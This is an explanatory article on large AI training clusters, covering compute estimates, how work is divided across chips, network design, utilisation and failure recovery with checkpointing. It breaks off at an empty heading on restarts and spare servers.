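# Large-scale AI training clusters: how they differ from ordinary data centres and why governments track them

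## What a training run asks of a computer, and what an ordinary data centre provides

A large-scale AI training cluster is a group of AI chips, often tens or hundreds of thousands, joined by a fast network so that they can work on one model at once. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI need clusters of this size because a small group of chips would take too long to train their largest models. The clusters sit inside data centres, the same broad type of building that houses the computers behind email, web search and banking. Governments have started to count these clusters and write rules for them because a cluster's size limits how large a training run its user can carry out.

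Training clusters differ from ordinary data centres mainly in the work they do. An ordinary data centre handles a very large number of small requests, almost all independent of each other, so one person's search does not have to wait for another person's email. A training run is a single calculation that lasts weeks or months and proceeds in steps. In each step, every chip works on its share, and the chips must combine their results before the next step can begin. A late chip therefore delays all the others, and a chip that stops may halt the whole run.

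### The ordinary data centre

The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy demand from AI* divides data centres into three types: enterprise sites, which a company runs for itself; colocation and service-provider sites, which rent out space or machines; and the "hyperscale" sites of the largest technology firms. The basic unit in all of them is the server, a computer that people reach only over a network and that usually has one or two general-purpose processors (CPUs). The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 30.9 million servers were running in the United States in 2024. Most were still conventional, and about 4.2 million had AI chips or similar accelerators.

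A conventional server does not draw much power. *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, a blog post by Mytton that uses the laboratory's previous report, gives an average of 365 watts for a two-processor server from 2007 to 2023, and 600 to 750 watts in data from 2023 and 2024. Operators stack servers in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts the most common rack at 4 to 5 kilowatts (kW), based on a spring 2026 survey of more than 800 owners and operators by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. That is enough power for five to eight of the newer servers.

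In the Uptime survey, Donnellan and colleagues averaged the power of a typical rack at each site and got just over 11 kW, but without a few very dense sites the average is 7.8 kW. About 76% of respondents had no racks of 30 kW or more. *What is Going on with Rack Density*, a blog post by the vendor Upsite, reports a much higher average from a survey by the trade association AFCOM: 27 kW in 2026, up from 16 kW a year earlier. Such a large jump in one year may partly reflect who answered. The Uptime survey is the better guide to ordinary data centres because it gives the full spread of answers and separates out the dense sites.

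The IEA's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data centre at around 10 to 25 megawatts (MW) and a hyperscale, AI-focused one at 100 MW or more. Ordinary sites are growing too. In Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026), which reports on the same spring survey, 24% of respondents had 30 MW or more of IT power, meaning electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, up from 12% in 2023. Across the Uptime sample, cooling and electrical losses add about 50% to the energy that hardware uses.

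Hardware breaks constantly at this scale. The University of Maryland's teaching text *Warehouse-Scale Computers* gives the example of a site with 50,000 servers, each running for an average of 25 years before it fails. The operator should still plan for five failures a day. Ordinary data centres handle failures mostly in software, and *The Datacenter as a Computer* (Barroso, Hölzle and Ranganathan, 2018) describes how Google's engineers do it. They keep copies of the data and of the running program on several machines. Monitoring software checks whether each server is responding, and when one slows down or stops, it sends new requests to the others. No operation may depend on one particular server to make progress. Some customers' programs cannot run as several copies, so a cloud operator can move these to another machine, while they are running, before planned maintenance. Most operators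 in the Uptime survey also have at least one spare unit of power and cooling equipment, and many have a complete second set.

All this works because the requests are independent. It is harder when one answer needs many servers together. Barroso and colleagues give the example of a service in which each server is slow one time in a hundred. If one server can handle a request alone, 1% of requests are slow. If a request has to collect results from 100 servers, 63% are slow, because the answer has to wait for the slowest server. Operators can reduce the delays by giving the same work to two machines and using whichever result comes first. The problem is most severe in a training run, because each step needs results from all the chips and there are a great many steps. Duplicating every chip would double the cost.

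### AI chips and their arithmetic

A neural network consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a computer runs it by repeatedly multiplying large tables of numbers. AI chips specialise in this multiplication. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known; Google has its TPU, Amazon its Trainium and Huawei its Ascend. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of some 500 large systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. When a chip was missing from an existing catalogue of AI hardware, they decided whether to include it by looking for circuits dedicated to multiplying such tables, memory fast enough to keep those circuits supplied, and support for the short number formats that AI training uses. Manufacturers pack the chips tightly. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, fits 72 GPUs across 18 servers in a single rack.

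The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A machine's speed is the number of these it can do each second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022 and has become the industry's yardstick, has a theoretical peak of 989 trillion (9.89 × 10¹⁴) FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

A chip can process more numbers per second when each number has fewer bits, because shorter numbers take up less memory, travel faster between chips and need smaller circuits. An H100's peak is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits, twice its peak at 16. Shorter numbers are also coarser. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16. The resulting rounding error can build up over a long run and spoil the model, so engineers tend to use longer formats for the parts of the calculation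 most sensitive to it. Pilz and colleagues note that between 2019 and early 2025 training moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and in part to 8-bit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, believes that most frontier training runs now use 8 bits, while inference, the everyday use of a finished model, is more likely to use a 4-bit format. It explains its reasoning in the *Methodology* for its survey of data centres.

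Nvidia's data sheets normally give figures twice as high as these because they assume "sparsity", a regular pattern of zeros in the data that lets the chip skip half of the work. Large training runs generally don't use sparsity. Epoch AI halves the H100's advertised 8-bit figure of 3.958 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

Sites contain different chips, so a chip count alone is a poor measure of capacity. Epoch AI therefore converts capacity into H100-equivalents (H100e) by adding up the theoretical 8-bit performance of all the chips at a site and dividing by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵. A newer chip with twice the H100's 8-bit peak counts as two. The conversion leaves out memory and the network, so two sites with the same H100e may differ greatly in how well they train models. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their data, since theoretical performance does not necessarily match usefulness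 for large-scale training.

### How much computing goes into a run

Training a frontier model usually starts with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next piece of a very large body of text from what came before. After every batch, the chips calculate how to adjust each parameter to make those predictions slightly better. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a scoring program or another model grades the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage includes a lot of inference because the model has to generate the attempts.

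Inference for the public is more like the work of an ordinary data centre than training is. Requests come from separate users at different times, and a small group of chips can handle each one. Smith and colleagues account for this in their estimates of electricity use by assuming that AI servers run at 80% load in training and, for 2030, at 20% in inference.

They call that load "utilisation", a word with a narrower meaning in the study of training runs, where it is the share of the chips' theoretical peak that turns into arithmetic the model actually needed. A chip that is moving data about, or waiting for its neighbours, may look busy and draw plenty of power while it adds nothing to this share. Values of 30% or 40% are therefore no sign of idleness. With utilisation in this stricter sense, the total work in a run, its training compute, follows from one line:

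**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds. Two clusters that run for that long come out as follows.

| | 100,000 H100s | One million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Peak per chip | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
| Peak of the whole cluster | 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 1.979 × 10²¹ FLOP/s |
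| Utilisation | 40% | 30% |
| Useful arithmetic | 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 5.94 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Training compute in 90 days | about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Both sizes are realistic. The leading system that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation. By late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its successor, Colossus 2, had the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

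The second run in the table uses 15 times as many operations as the first. Most of the difference comes from having ten times as many chips. The shorter number format doubles the total, and lower utilisation reduces it by a quarter. An operation counts as one FLOP whether its numbers have 8 bits or 16, so the doubling is only a full gain if the model learns as well with the less precise arithmetic.

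Published estimates by outsiders put the training compute for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The cluster of 100,000 H100s could do the arithmetic for GPT-4 in about six days but would need nearly five months for Grok 4. The million-H100e cluster would take under ten hours for GPT-4 and under ten days for Grok 4.

The formula is simple to apply, but the result can easily be wrong because errors in its terms multiply. Someone who guesses 40% utilisation when the truth is 30% overstates the run by a third. If failures halt the cluster for a tenth of the 90 days, effective utilisation drops from 40% to 36%. The number of chips may be the hardest term for an outsider to estimate. Satellite photographs and building permits can give a fair idea of how many chips are at a site, but not of how many are working on the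 same model.

### Data centre and training cluster

Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings "may or may not be networked together", and developers may use them to experiment with models, train them or serve them to the public. A training cluster, by contrast, is a set of chips networked closely enough to share one training run. It may occupy one hall of a data centre or the entire site.

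The term "AI supercomputer", as Pilz and colleagues use it, falls somewhere in between. It means a system on one continuous campus that can support the training of large models and has at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. This is closer to a training cluster, though the definition is based on what the machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them for training.

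Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that a whole data centre is not necessarily devoted to a single training run, although much reporting on AI treats the size of a site as the size of a run. The operator can run many workloads at once or divide the site among several users. The formula gives about 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a run that uses all of Colossus 2's estimated capacity for 90 days at 30% utilisation. If half of the chips spent those months answering users' questions, the largest possible run would be half that size, and aerial photographs would not show the difference. Epoch AI also estimates that large AI data centres draw an average of 60 to 80% of their power capacity over time, because of idle time and maintenance.

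A cluster can also be larger than any of the data centres it occupies, because a developer with fast enough links between sites can train one model on chips in several places.

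## Splitting one run across thousands of chips, and the network that joins them

The link speed a cluster needs depends on what its chips send each other, and most of that traffic repeats in the same pattern at every step of the run. Llama 3 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024, is a good example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the layout of its training run in detail. Meta and others have since built much larger clusters, but engineers still divide the work in largely the same ways.

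### One training step

A step starts with a batch of text. For Llama 3 405B, the batch was about 16.8 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), in 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens each. In the forward pass, the chips run the text through the model's layers in order. Each layer takes numbers called activations from the layer before and multiplies them by its own parameters. The last layer predicts each next token, and the chips measure how far the predictions are from the real text.

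In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and calculate each parameter's gradient, which is how much a small change in that parameter would affect the error. Chips that worked on different parts of the batch get different gradients for the same parameter, so they exchange and average them. In the update, a program called the optimiser shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the next batch can begin.

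The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore puts the total at roughly six operations per parameter per token, plus a smaller term that grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3 405B, that comes to 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip that Meta measured, one H100 would take 28 hours to complete a single step and about 3,000 years to complete the whole run. With 16,384 H100s, a step took about six seconds, and the run needed roughly 900,000 steps.

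No chip can start the next step until every chip has sent its gradients and it has received the average. If 16,383 chips finish in six seconds and one takes seven, the step lasts seven seconds. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where the same training job ran at different speeds with the same settings. Engineers found nothing unusual when they tested single chips, but they eventually used detailed timings to trace the problem to about 0.5% of the machines, which were much slower than the rest. Peak utilisation became consistent once they excluded those machines.

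This small share of slow machines matters because a large job will almost certainly include at least one. Suppose that one server in 200 is slow and the scheduling software picks servers at random. A job on eight servers has a 96% chance of getting only good ones. For a job on 1,536 servers, the number used in ByteDance's largest test (12,288 chips), the chance is about 1 in 2,200.

A late message has the same effect as a slow chip. A single training step involves many millions of data transfers, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), and one late transfer can leave chips idle across the whole job.

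### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers use many chips for memory as well as speed. At two bytes each, the parameters of Llama 3 405B take up 810 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Training also needs room for the gradients, the activations and the optimiser's records, so even a single copy of the model has to be spread over many chips. *TRANSIT* (2026) points out that chips engineers add mainly for their memory may contribute little extra speed, because they also add communication.

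Engineers combine four main methods, which differ in what each chip holds and what it has to send.

| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often | Link it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model, or its part of one, and a share of the batch | Gradients | Once per step | Can be slower and longer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Activations, and their gradients on the way back | Once per small group of sequences, in each direction | Moderate speed, short delay |
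| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large matrix in a layer | Partial results | Several times per layer | The fastest available |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts" in a layer | Tokens for experts elsewhere, and the results | Twice per layer, in each direction | Fast between all chips at once |

The Llama 3 405B training run used 8-way tensor, 16-way pipeline and 128-way data parallelism. This means 128 chips (8 × 16) held each copy of the model, and the run used 128 copies, for a total of 16,384 chips.

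### Data parallelism and the cost of an exchange

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes its own part of the batch, which for Llama 3 405B was 16 sequences. At the end of each step, the copies have to average their gradients. They usually do this with an all-reduce, which adds up the numbers from all the chips and gives every chip the total.

The ring version of an all-reduce is the easiest to follow. With *n* chips in a ring, each chip cuts its list of gradients into *n* equal pieces. In every round it passes one piece to the next chip and receives another from the chip behind it, which it adds to its own numbers. After *n* − 1 rounds, each chip has one piece with the contributions of all the chips. In another *n* − 1 rounds, the chips pass these finished pieces around until they all have the full set. Engineers call the two halves reduce-scatter and all-gather. Each round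 moves 1/*n* of the list, so every chip sends

**2(*n* − 1)/*n* × bytes of gradients per chip**

The factor is 1 for two chips and 1.98 for 128, and it never reaches 2. A bigger ring therefore hardly increases the data per chip, but it does add rounds, each with its own delay. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that these delays had become a serious problem for Meta at Llama 4's scale. Their team adopted older methods from scientific supercomputing, including one in which the distance between partners doubles every round. With 128 chips, that method takes seven rounds, compared with 127 for half of a ring all-reduce.

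In Llama 3's layout, each chip held 405 billion ÷ 128, or about 3.2 billion, parameters. At two bytes per gradient, the gradients take up 6.3 GB, and the formula gives 12.6 GB for each chip to send. Each chip had its own 400 Gbit/s network link, which carries 50 GB per second, so the exchange would take about 0.25 seconds of a six-second step. At 1 Gbit/s, the speed of a basic office connection, it would take 100 seconds. The chips would then be waiting most of the time, and a 67-day run would take about three years.

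The real traffic was somewhat heavier because Meta added up the gradients in a 32-bit format to avoid rounding errors, which doubled the data sent in the first half of the exchange. If the second half stayed at 16 bits, each chip sent about 19 GB, which takes 0.38 seconds at full speed.

Much of this time doesn't slow training, because the chips can compute while they send. A chip that has finished the backward pass for the last layers can send their gradients while it works on earlier layers. Meta also used sharding, in which each chip stores only a slice of the gradients and the optimiser's records and fetches the parameters it lacks from the others. The parameters each chip will need are known in advance, so it can request them early. This overlap makes data parallelism the method best suited to long distances and slower links.

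### Pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, which were split into 16 stages of about eight layers each. Each stage runs a small group of sequences, called a micro-batch, through its layers, passes the activations to the next stage and starts on the next micro-batch. The activations for one sequence are 8,192 tokens × 16,384 numbers per token × 2 bytes per number, or 268 MB, which takes about 5 milliseconds to send over a 400 Gbit/s link.

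The larger drawback is idle time. The last stage is idle until the first micro-batch reaches it, and other stages run out of work at the end of the step. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of this idle time (the "bubble") to working time as (stages − 1) ÷ (*V* × micro-batches), where *V* is the number of separate blocks of layers on each chip. With 16 stages, 16 micro-batches and one block per chip, the ratio is 15/16, so the chips would be idle almost as long as they worked. Eight smaller blocks per chip reduce it to about 12%, but each micro-batch must then pass through the whole chain of chips eight times.

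Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer. Each of eight chips multiplies its own slice, and the eight must combine their partial results before the layer can continue. In the usual design, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. By the all-reduce formula, each chip sends about 470 MB every time they combine results for one of Llama 3's sequences. With eight layers and 16 sequences per step, that happens about 500 times, so each chip sends roughly 240 GB per step, nearly 20 times the 12.6 GB for the gradients.

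At 400 Gbit/s this would take almost five seconds of a six-second step, and it is hard to overlap with other work because the next operation usually needs the result. Over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips, an H100 can send 450 GB per second, which cuts the time to about half a second. Meta therefore kept each tensor-parallel group within one eight-chip server.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had to train its V3 model with slower links between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had modified to comply with regulations and that had less than half the NVLink speed. The engineers decided against tensor parallelism for training because the links were too slow for it.

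DeepSeek relied on expert parallelism instead. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. In each layer with experts, a small routing calculation picks eight of 256 experts for the token, and one further expert processes every token. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send tokens to each other and return the results. Engineers call this pattern all-to-all because any chip may have to send data to any other.

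Spreading a model's experts across many chips strains the network, since many chips may send data to the same one at once. Links inside DeepSeek's servers were about four times as fast as those between them, so its engineers reduced the load by limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. A token needs to cross the slower network only once per server, even when several of its experts are there, because NVLink, the faster link inside the server, carries it to the chips that hold them.

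The methods nest inside each other, with the most demanding one on the shortest links. For Llama 3, this meant tensor parallelism within a server, then pipeline parallelism, then data parallelism across the whole cluster. To train on much longer texts of 131,072 tokens, Meta also split each sequence 16 ways and reduced the number of copies of the model from 128 to eight. Nesting keeps the groups of chips that exchange data fairly small. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that even in a job of tens of thousands of chips, the largest group has only hundreds.

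### Scale-up: the fast links among neighbouring chips

A training cluster has two layers of network to match these needs. The scale-up network joins a small group of chips so closely that they behave almost like one processor. In Meta's Llama 3 cluster, that group was the eight chips in a server. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, it is 72 chips in one rack. Each of those chips can send 900 GB per second to the others, 18 times as much as a 400 Gbit/s network link can carry.

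Zhao and colleagues calculate what this would mean for expert parallelism. If each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, the exchanges for one layer take 121 microseconds over a 400 Gbit/s link and 6.7 microseconds inside the 72-chip rack. Their example is about inference, and they stress that it is an untested theoretical limit. But training needs the same kind of exchange, so faster scale-up links should help training too.

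Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has a scale-up group more than five times as large, joining 384 Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers. *StrataCL* (2026) describes 12 computing racks of four servers each, with one level of switches connecting the eight chips within a server and another connecting the servers. The system also has two separate, slower networks. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) identifies these as a scale-out network that connects only the AI chips and an ordinary data-centre network for everything else.

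Google's TPUs send most of this traffic over direct links between neighbouring chips rather than through a central switch. The chips form a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges also join up, a shape called a torus. Optical switches, which redirect beams of light with tiny mirrors, link blocks of 64 chips into larger grids and can leave out a faulty block. Google's TPU v4 system connected 4,096 chips this way. Data for a distant chip has to pass through several others, so the layout works best when chips mainly exchange data with their neighbours, as they do in a ring all-reduce.

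### Scale-out: the network between racks

The scale-out network joins racks and halls into one cluster. Meta's training racks connect both to this network and to an ordinary data-centre network, and Gangidi and colleagues explain why the company keeps the two separate. The ordinary network brings in training data and carries away logs and checkpoints (saved copies of a run's state), while the scale-out network carries only traffic between AI chips.

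Ordinary data-centre traffic consists of many separate flows that start at unrelated times. A switch can assign each flow to a path at random, and the load evens out. Training produces far fewer flows, but they start and stop within milliseconds of each other, and a single one can fill a link. If eight such flows are assigned at random to eight paths, the chance that each gets its own is about 1 in 400. Two flows that share a path take twice as long, which delays the whole training step.

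Training clusters also differ from ordinary data centres in their network hardware. They use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card write straight into another machine's memory without involving the CPU or the operating system, and they have far more network capacity per server. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 chips in which each eight-chip server has eight 400 Gbit/s links for exchanging gradients. Storage has a separate 200 Gbit/s network.

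#### Fat trees and oversubscription

Operators usually arrange the switches of a scale-out network as a "fat tree". Each switch in the lowest tier uses half its ports for chips and half for the tier above, so total capacity stays the same from one tier to the next. With 64-port switches, two tiers can connect 2,048 chips and three tiers can connect 65,536. Every extra tier adds cost and delay. Zhao and colleagues estimate a cost of $4,390 per connection for two tiers and $7,500 for three.

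An operator can save money by giving the upper tiers less capacity, which engineers call oversubscription. Meta's Llama 3 cluster had full capacity inside each pod of 3,072 chips, but only a seventh of that between pods. If all the chips sent data out of their pods at once, each would get about 57 Gbit/s. At that rate, the 12.6 GB gradient exchange would still take less than two seconds, mostly in the background, but the tensor-parallel traffic would take more than half a minute per step. Meta's scheduling software used the network layout when placing jobs to try to minimise traffic between pods.

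ByteDance's network for more than 10,000 chips had no oversubscription. For Llama 4, Meta reduced its ratio from 1:7 to 1:2.8. Si and colleagues say it did so to support several forms of parallelism on a larger scale. The Llama 4 network covers several nearby buildings. The delay between chips in different racks of the same zone is 7 times as long as the delay within a rack. It is 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings. More capacity does not shorten these delays, so the engineers also had to change how the software sends data.

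Another way to save money is to build several smaller networks side by side. DeepSeek gave each of the eight chips in a server its own two-tier network. This design could connect 16,384 chips at the two-tier price, though the company installed only about 2,000. On 2,048 chips, each training step took 19.93 seconds with this design and 19.95 with a conventional layout, so the cheaper network was no slower at that size.

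OpenAI goes further and splits every 800 Gbit/s port into eight links of 100 Gbit/s, each to a different switch. A switch with 64 fast ports can then serve as one with 512 slower ports, so two tiers of switches can connect about 131,000 chips, while a conventional network would need three or four. By May 2026, this design was in use in all of OpenAI's largest clusters of Nvidia GB200 chips, including the one at Abilene, Texas, and in Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers.

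#### Congestion, and the choice between InfiniBand and Ethernet

Two technologies compete in scale-out networks: InfiniBand, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Ethernet, the standard in ordinary data centres. Zhao and colleagues found that a small message between switches took 3.7 microseconds over InfiniBand and 5.6 over Ethernet with RDMA. But InfiniBand hardware costs much more, and its switches usually have half as many ports. Meta trained Llama 3 405B over Ethernet and the smaller Llama 3 models over InfiniBand, and reports that it tuned both to perform equally well on these jobs. For large training runs, Ethernet's extra delay therefore seems to matter less than its greater tendency to congestion.

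That tendency can slow training considerably. *TRANSIT* cites earlier studies of working clusters in which congestion affected up to about 36% of training jobs and caused slowdowns of over 30% in some settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that a job on 512 chips can run two to three times slower if the scheduler scatters it across the cluster at random. To avoid this, Meta gave the links from each rack to the next tier twice the bandwidth that the chips could use, according to *meta's h100 clusters*, a page of technical notes.

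Software can also spread the load. For Llama 3, Meta divided the traffic between any two chips into 16 flows so that the switches had more pieces to distribute. OpenAI's newer method sends the packets of a single transfer over hundreds of paths. Each packet carries its final memory address, so the packets can arrive in any order. OpenAI reports "essentially no congestion in the core of the network" as a result, though this is its own assessment of a system it helped design.

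Meta (2026) announced a similar Ethernet method in August, intended for clusters of a million chips. In a test on 64 servers, it kept about 86% of its throughput when 1% of packets were lost. That is encouraging, but the test was very small compared with the intended scale.

### How utilisation changes with scale

All of this communication reduces utilisation. In 2021, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, combined tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on 3,072 chips and reached 52%. Later results look like this:

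| Source | Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 175 billion parameters | 3,072 | 59.1% |
| | | 12,288 | 55.2% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Llama 3 405B | 8,192 | 43% |
| | | 16,384 | 41% |
| | Same model, longer texts | 16,384 | 38% |
| Zhao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 39% or 44% |

Comparing these percentages between companies is risky. DeepSeek's two percentages describe the same run and differ only in how the engineers count the operations that relate tokens to each other. Both are percentages of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, although DeepSeek did part of the work in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. ByteDance also altered its model to make it run faster.

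ByteDance also used an older generation of chip, the A100. Meta's H100s have about three times the peak 16-bit speed, but its network links were only twice as fast as ByteDance's. Meta therefore had less network bandwidth relative to its computing power, which probably explains some of the gap between 55% and 41%.

Results from a single team are more informative. ByteDance trained 3.7 times as fast when it quadrupled its chips from 3,072 to 12,288. Over the same range, utilization with the older Megatron-LM software fell more steeply, from 48.7% to 41.2%, so good engineering recovers some of the loss. Doubling the number of chips for Llama 3 lowered utilization by only two percentage points.

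In both tests the total batch stayed the same size, so adding chips left each one with less work. Meta gives this as the reason for its drop. With twice as many copies of the model, each copy gets half as many sequences, and the idle time in the pipeline takes up a larger part of the step. When ByteDance increased the batch along with the number of chips, for a model with 530 billion parameters, speed grew almost in proportion. There is a limit to increasing the batch, because beyond some size the model learns less from each additional token. How far utilisation falls in a very large cluster therefore depends partly on how large a batch the model can use.

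*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a Swiss language model, on up to 4,096 chips. Once the run was stable, its main bottleneck was communication between the chips, partly because they exchanged many small messages.

Si and colleagues describe Meta's replacement for Nvidia's standard communication library, for use on clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia's library copies data into a temporary buffer before sending it, which uses some of the chip's processing capacity. Meta's sends the data directly from where it is stored and limits how much is in transit at once. It shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%, and jobs on 96,000 chips started up to 11 times as fast. These figures are relative to Nvidia's library, so they don't measure what share of its peak the cluster reached. The utilisation measurements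 in the table stop at 16,384 chips, so a figure of 30% or 40% for a run on 100,000 chips or more is an extrapolation.

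## Keeping a run going when chips fail

Utilisation figures leave out the time a cluster loses to breakdowns over weeks of training. An ordinary data centre can send a failed server's requests elsewhere, but a training run needs every chip's results at every step.

Most large training systems need every chip to be working at the same time, as Salpekar, Varma and colleagues explain in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), an account of Meta's experience. If one chip fails, software stops the whole job, finds a replacement, reconnects all the chips and goes back to the last checkpoint. Servers with GPUs also fail orders of magnitude more often than general cloud machines, according to evidence cited in *TrainMover* (2024).

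### How often a large run breaks down

In 2024, Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, an average of one unexpected interruption about every 3.1 hours. Salpekar and colleagues give similar counts for a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips.

| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 405B | Later Meta job |
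|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU main memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on a server's internal connections (PCIe) | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
| Other | 72 (17%) | 188 (28%) |
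| Total | 419 | 678 |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists faulty GPUs at 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. GPU faults of all kinds caused 64% of the interruptions.

Each chip was quite reliable. The record works out at one interruption per 50,700 chip-hours, or nearly six years of work by a single chip. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that network link failures alone would stop a job on 100,000 GPUs within half an hour, even if the link between each GPU's network card and its switch lasted five years on average.

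Meta's newer figures give one interval longer than 30 minutes and one shorter. The job on 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, with eight chips per server, a job on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. But Salpekar and colleagues put the actual interval at that size at 18 minutes. If both figures are right, interruptions increase faster than the number of chips.

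### Checkpoints and how often to save them

A checkpoint holds the model's parameters, the optimiser's records and the run's position in the training data. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a common type of optimiser needs six times as much memory as the parameters. At that ratio, a checkpoint for Llama 3 405B would be about 5.7 terabytes.

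Saving often takes time away from training, while saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. The Young–Daly rule, which comes from scientific computing, gives the best compromise:

**best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × mean time between failures)**

To see why, call the interval *T*, the time to save *C* and the mean time between failures *M*. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the cluster's time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so repeated work takes up another *T*/2*M*. The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which happens at *T* = √(2*CM*), and the loss is then √(2*C*/*M*). With a failure every 30 minutes (1,800 seconds), the rule gives:

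| Time to save | Best interval | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | √(2 × 60 × 1,800) = 465 seconds | 12.9% | 12.9% | 26% |
| 5 seconds | √(2 × 5 × 1,800) = 134 seconds | 3.7% | 3.7% | 7% |
| 1 second | √(2 × 1 × 1,800) = 60 seconds | 1.7% | 1.7% | 3% |

At Llama 3's rate of one failure every 3.1 hours, a run with 60-second saves would lose only about 10% of its time. The rule is an approximation that works best when the interval between saves is much shorter than the time between failures, so the 26% figure is rougher than the other results.

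Engineers shorten the pause for each checkpoint by quickly copying the chips' data into the server's ordinary memory, then writing it to storage after training has resumed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that checkpoints on Nvidia's cluster of GB200 chips used to stop work for 60 seconds and now stop it for less than one. ByteDance can save a checkpoint at every step using less than 0.9% of training time, according to Wan and colleagues. Its system also keeps backup copies on other machines, chosen so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both the original and the copy. Training can then restart without waiting for terabytes of data from remote storage. Google was already using copies in memory in 2023, when its engineers recovered from a failure by taking the model's state from another, intact copy of the model, according to *Gemini* (2023).

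Faster disks may not speed up checkpoint saves much. On the cluster of 504 B200 chips described in *From Detection to Recovery*, saves used on average only 16% of the storage system's maximum write speed, and requests were queuing before they reached it. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four servers.

### Restarts and spare servers

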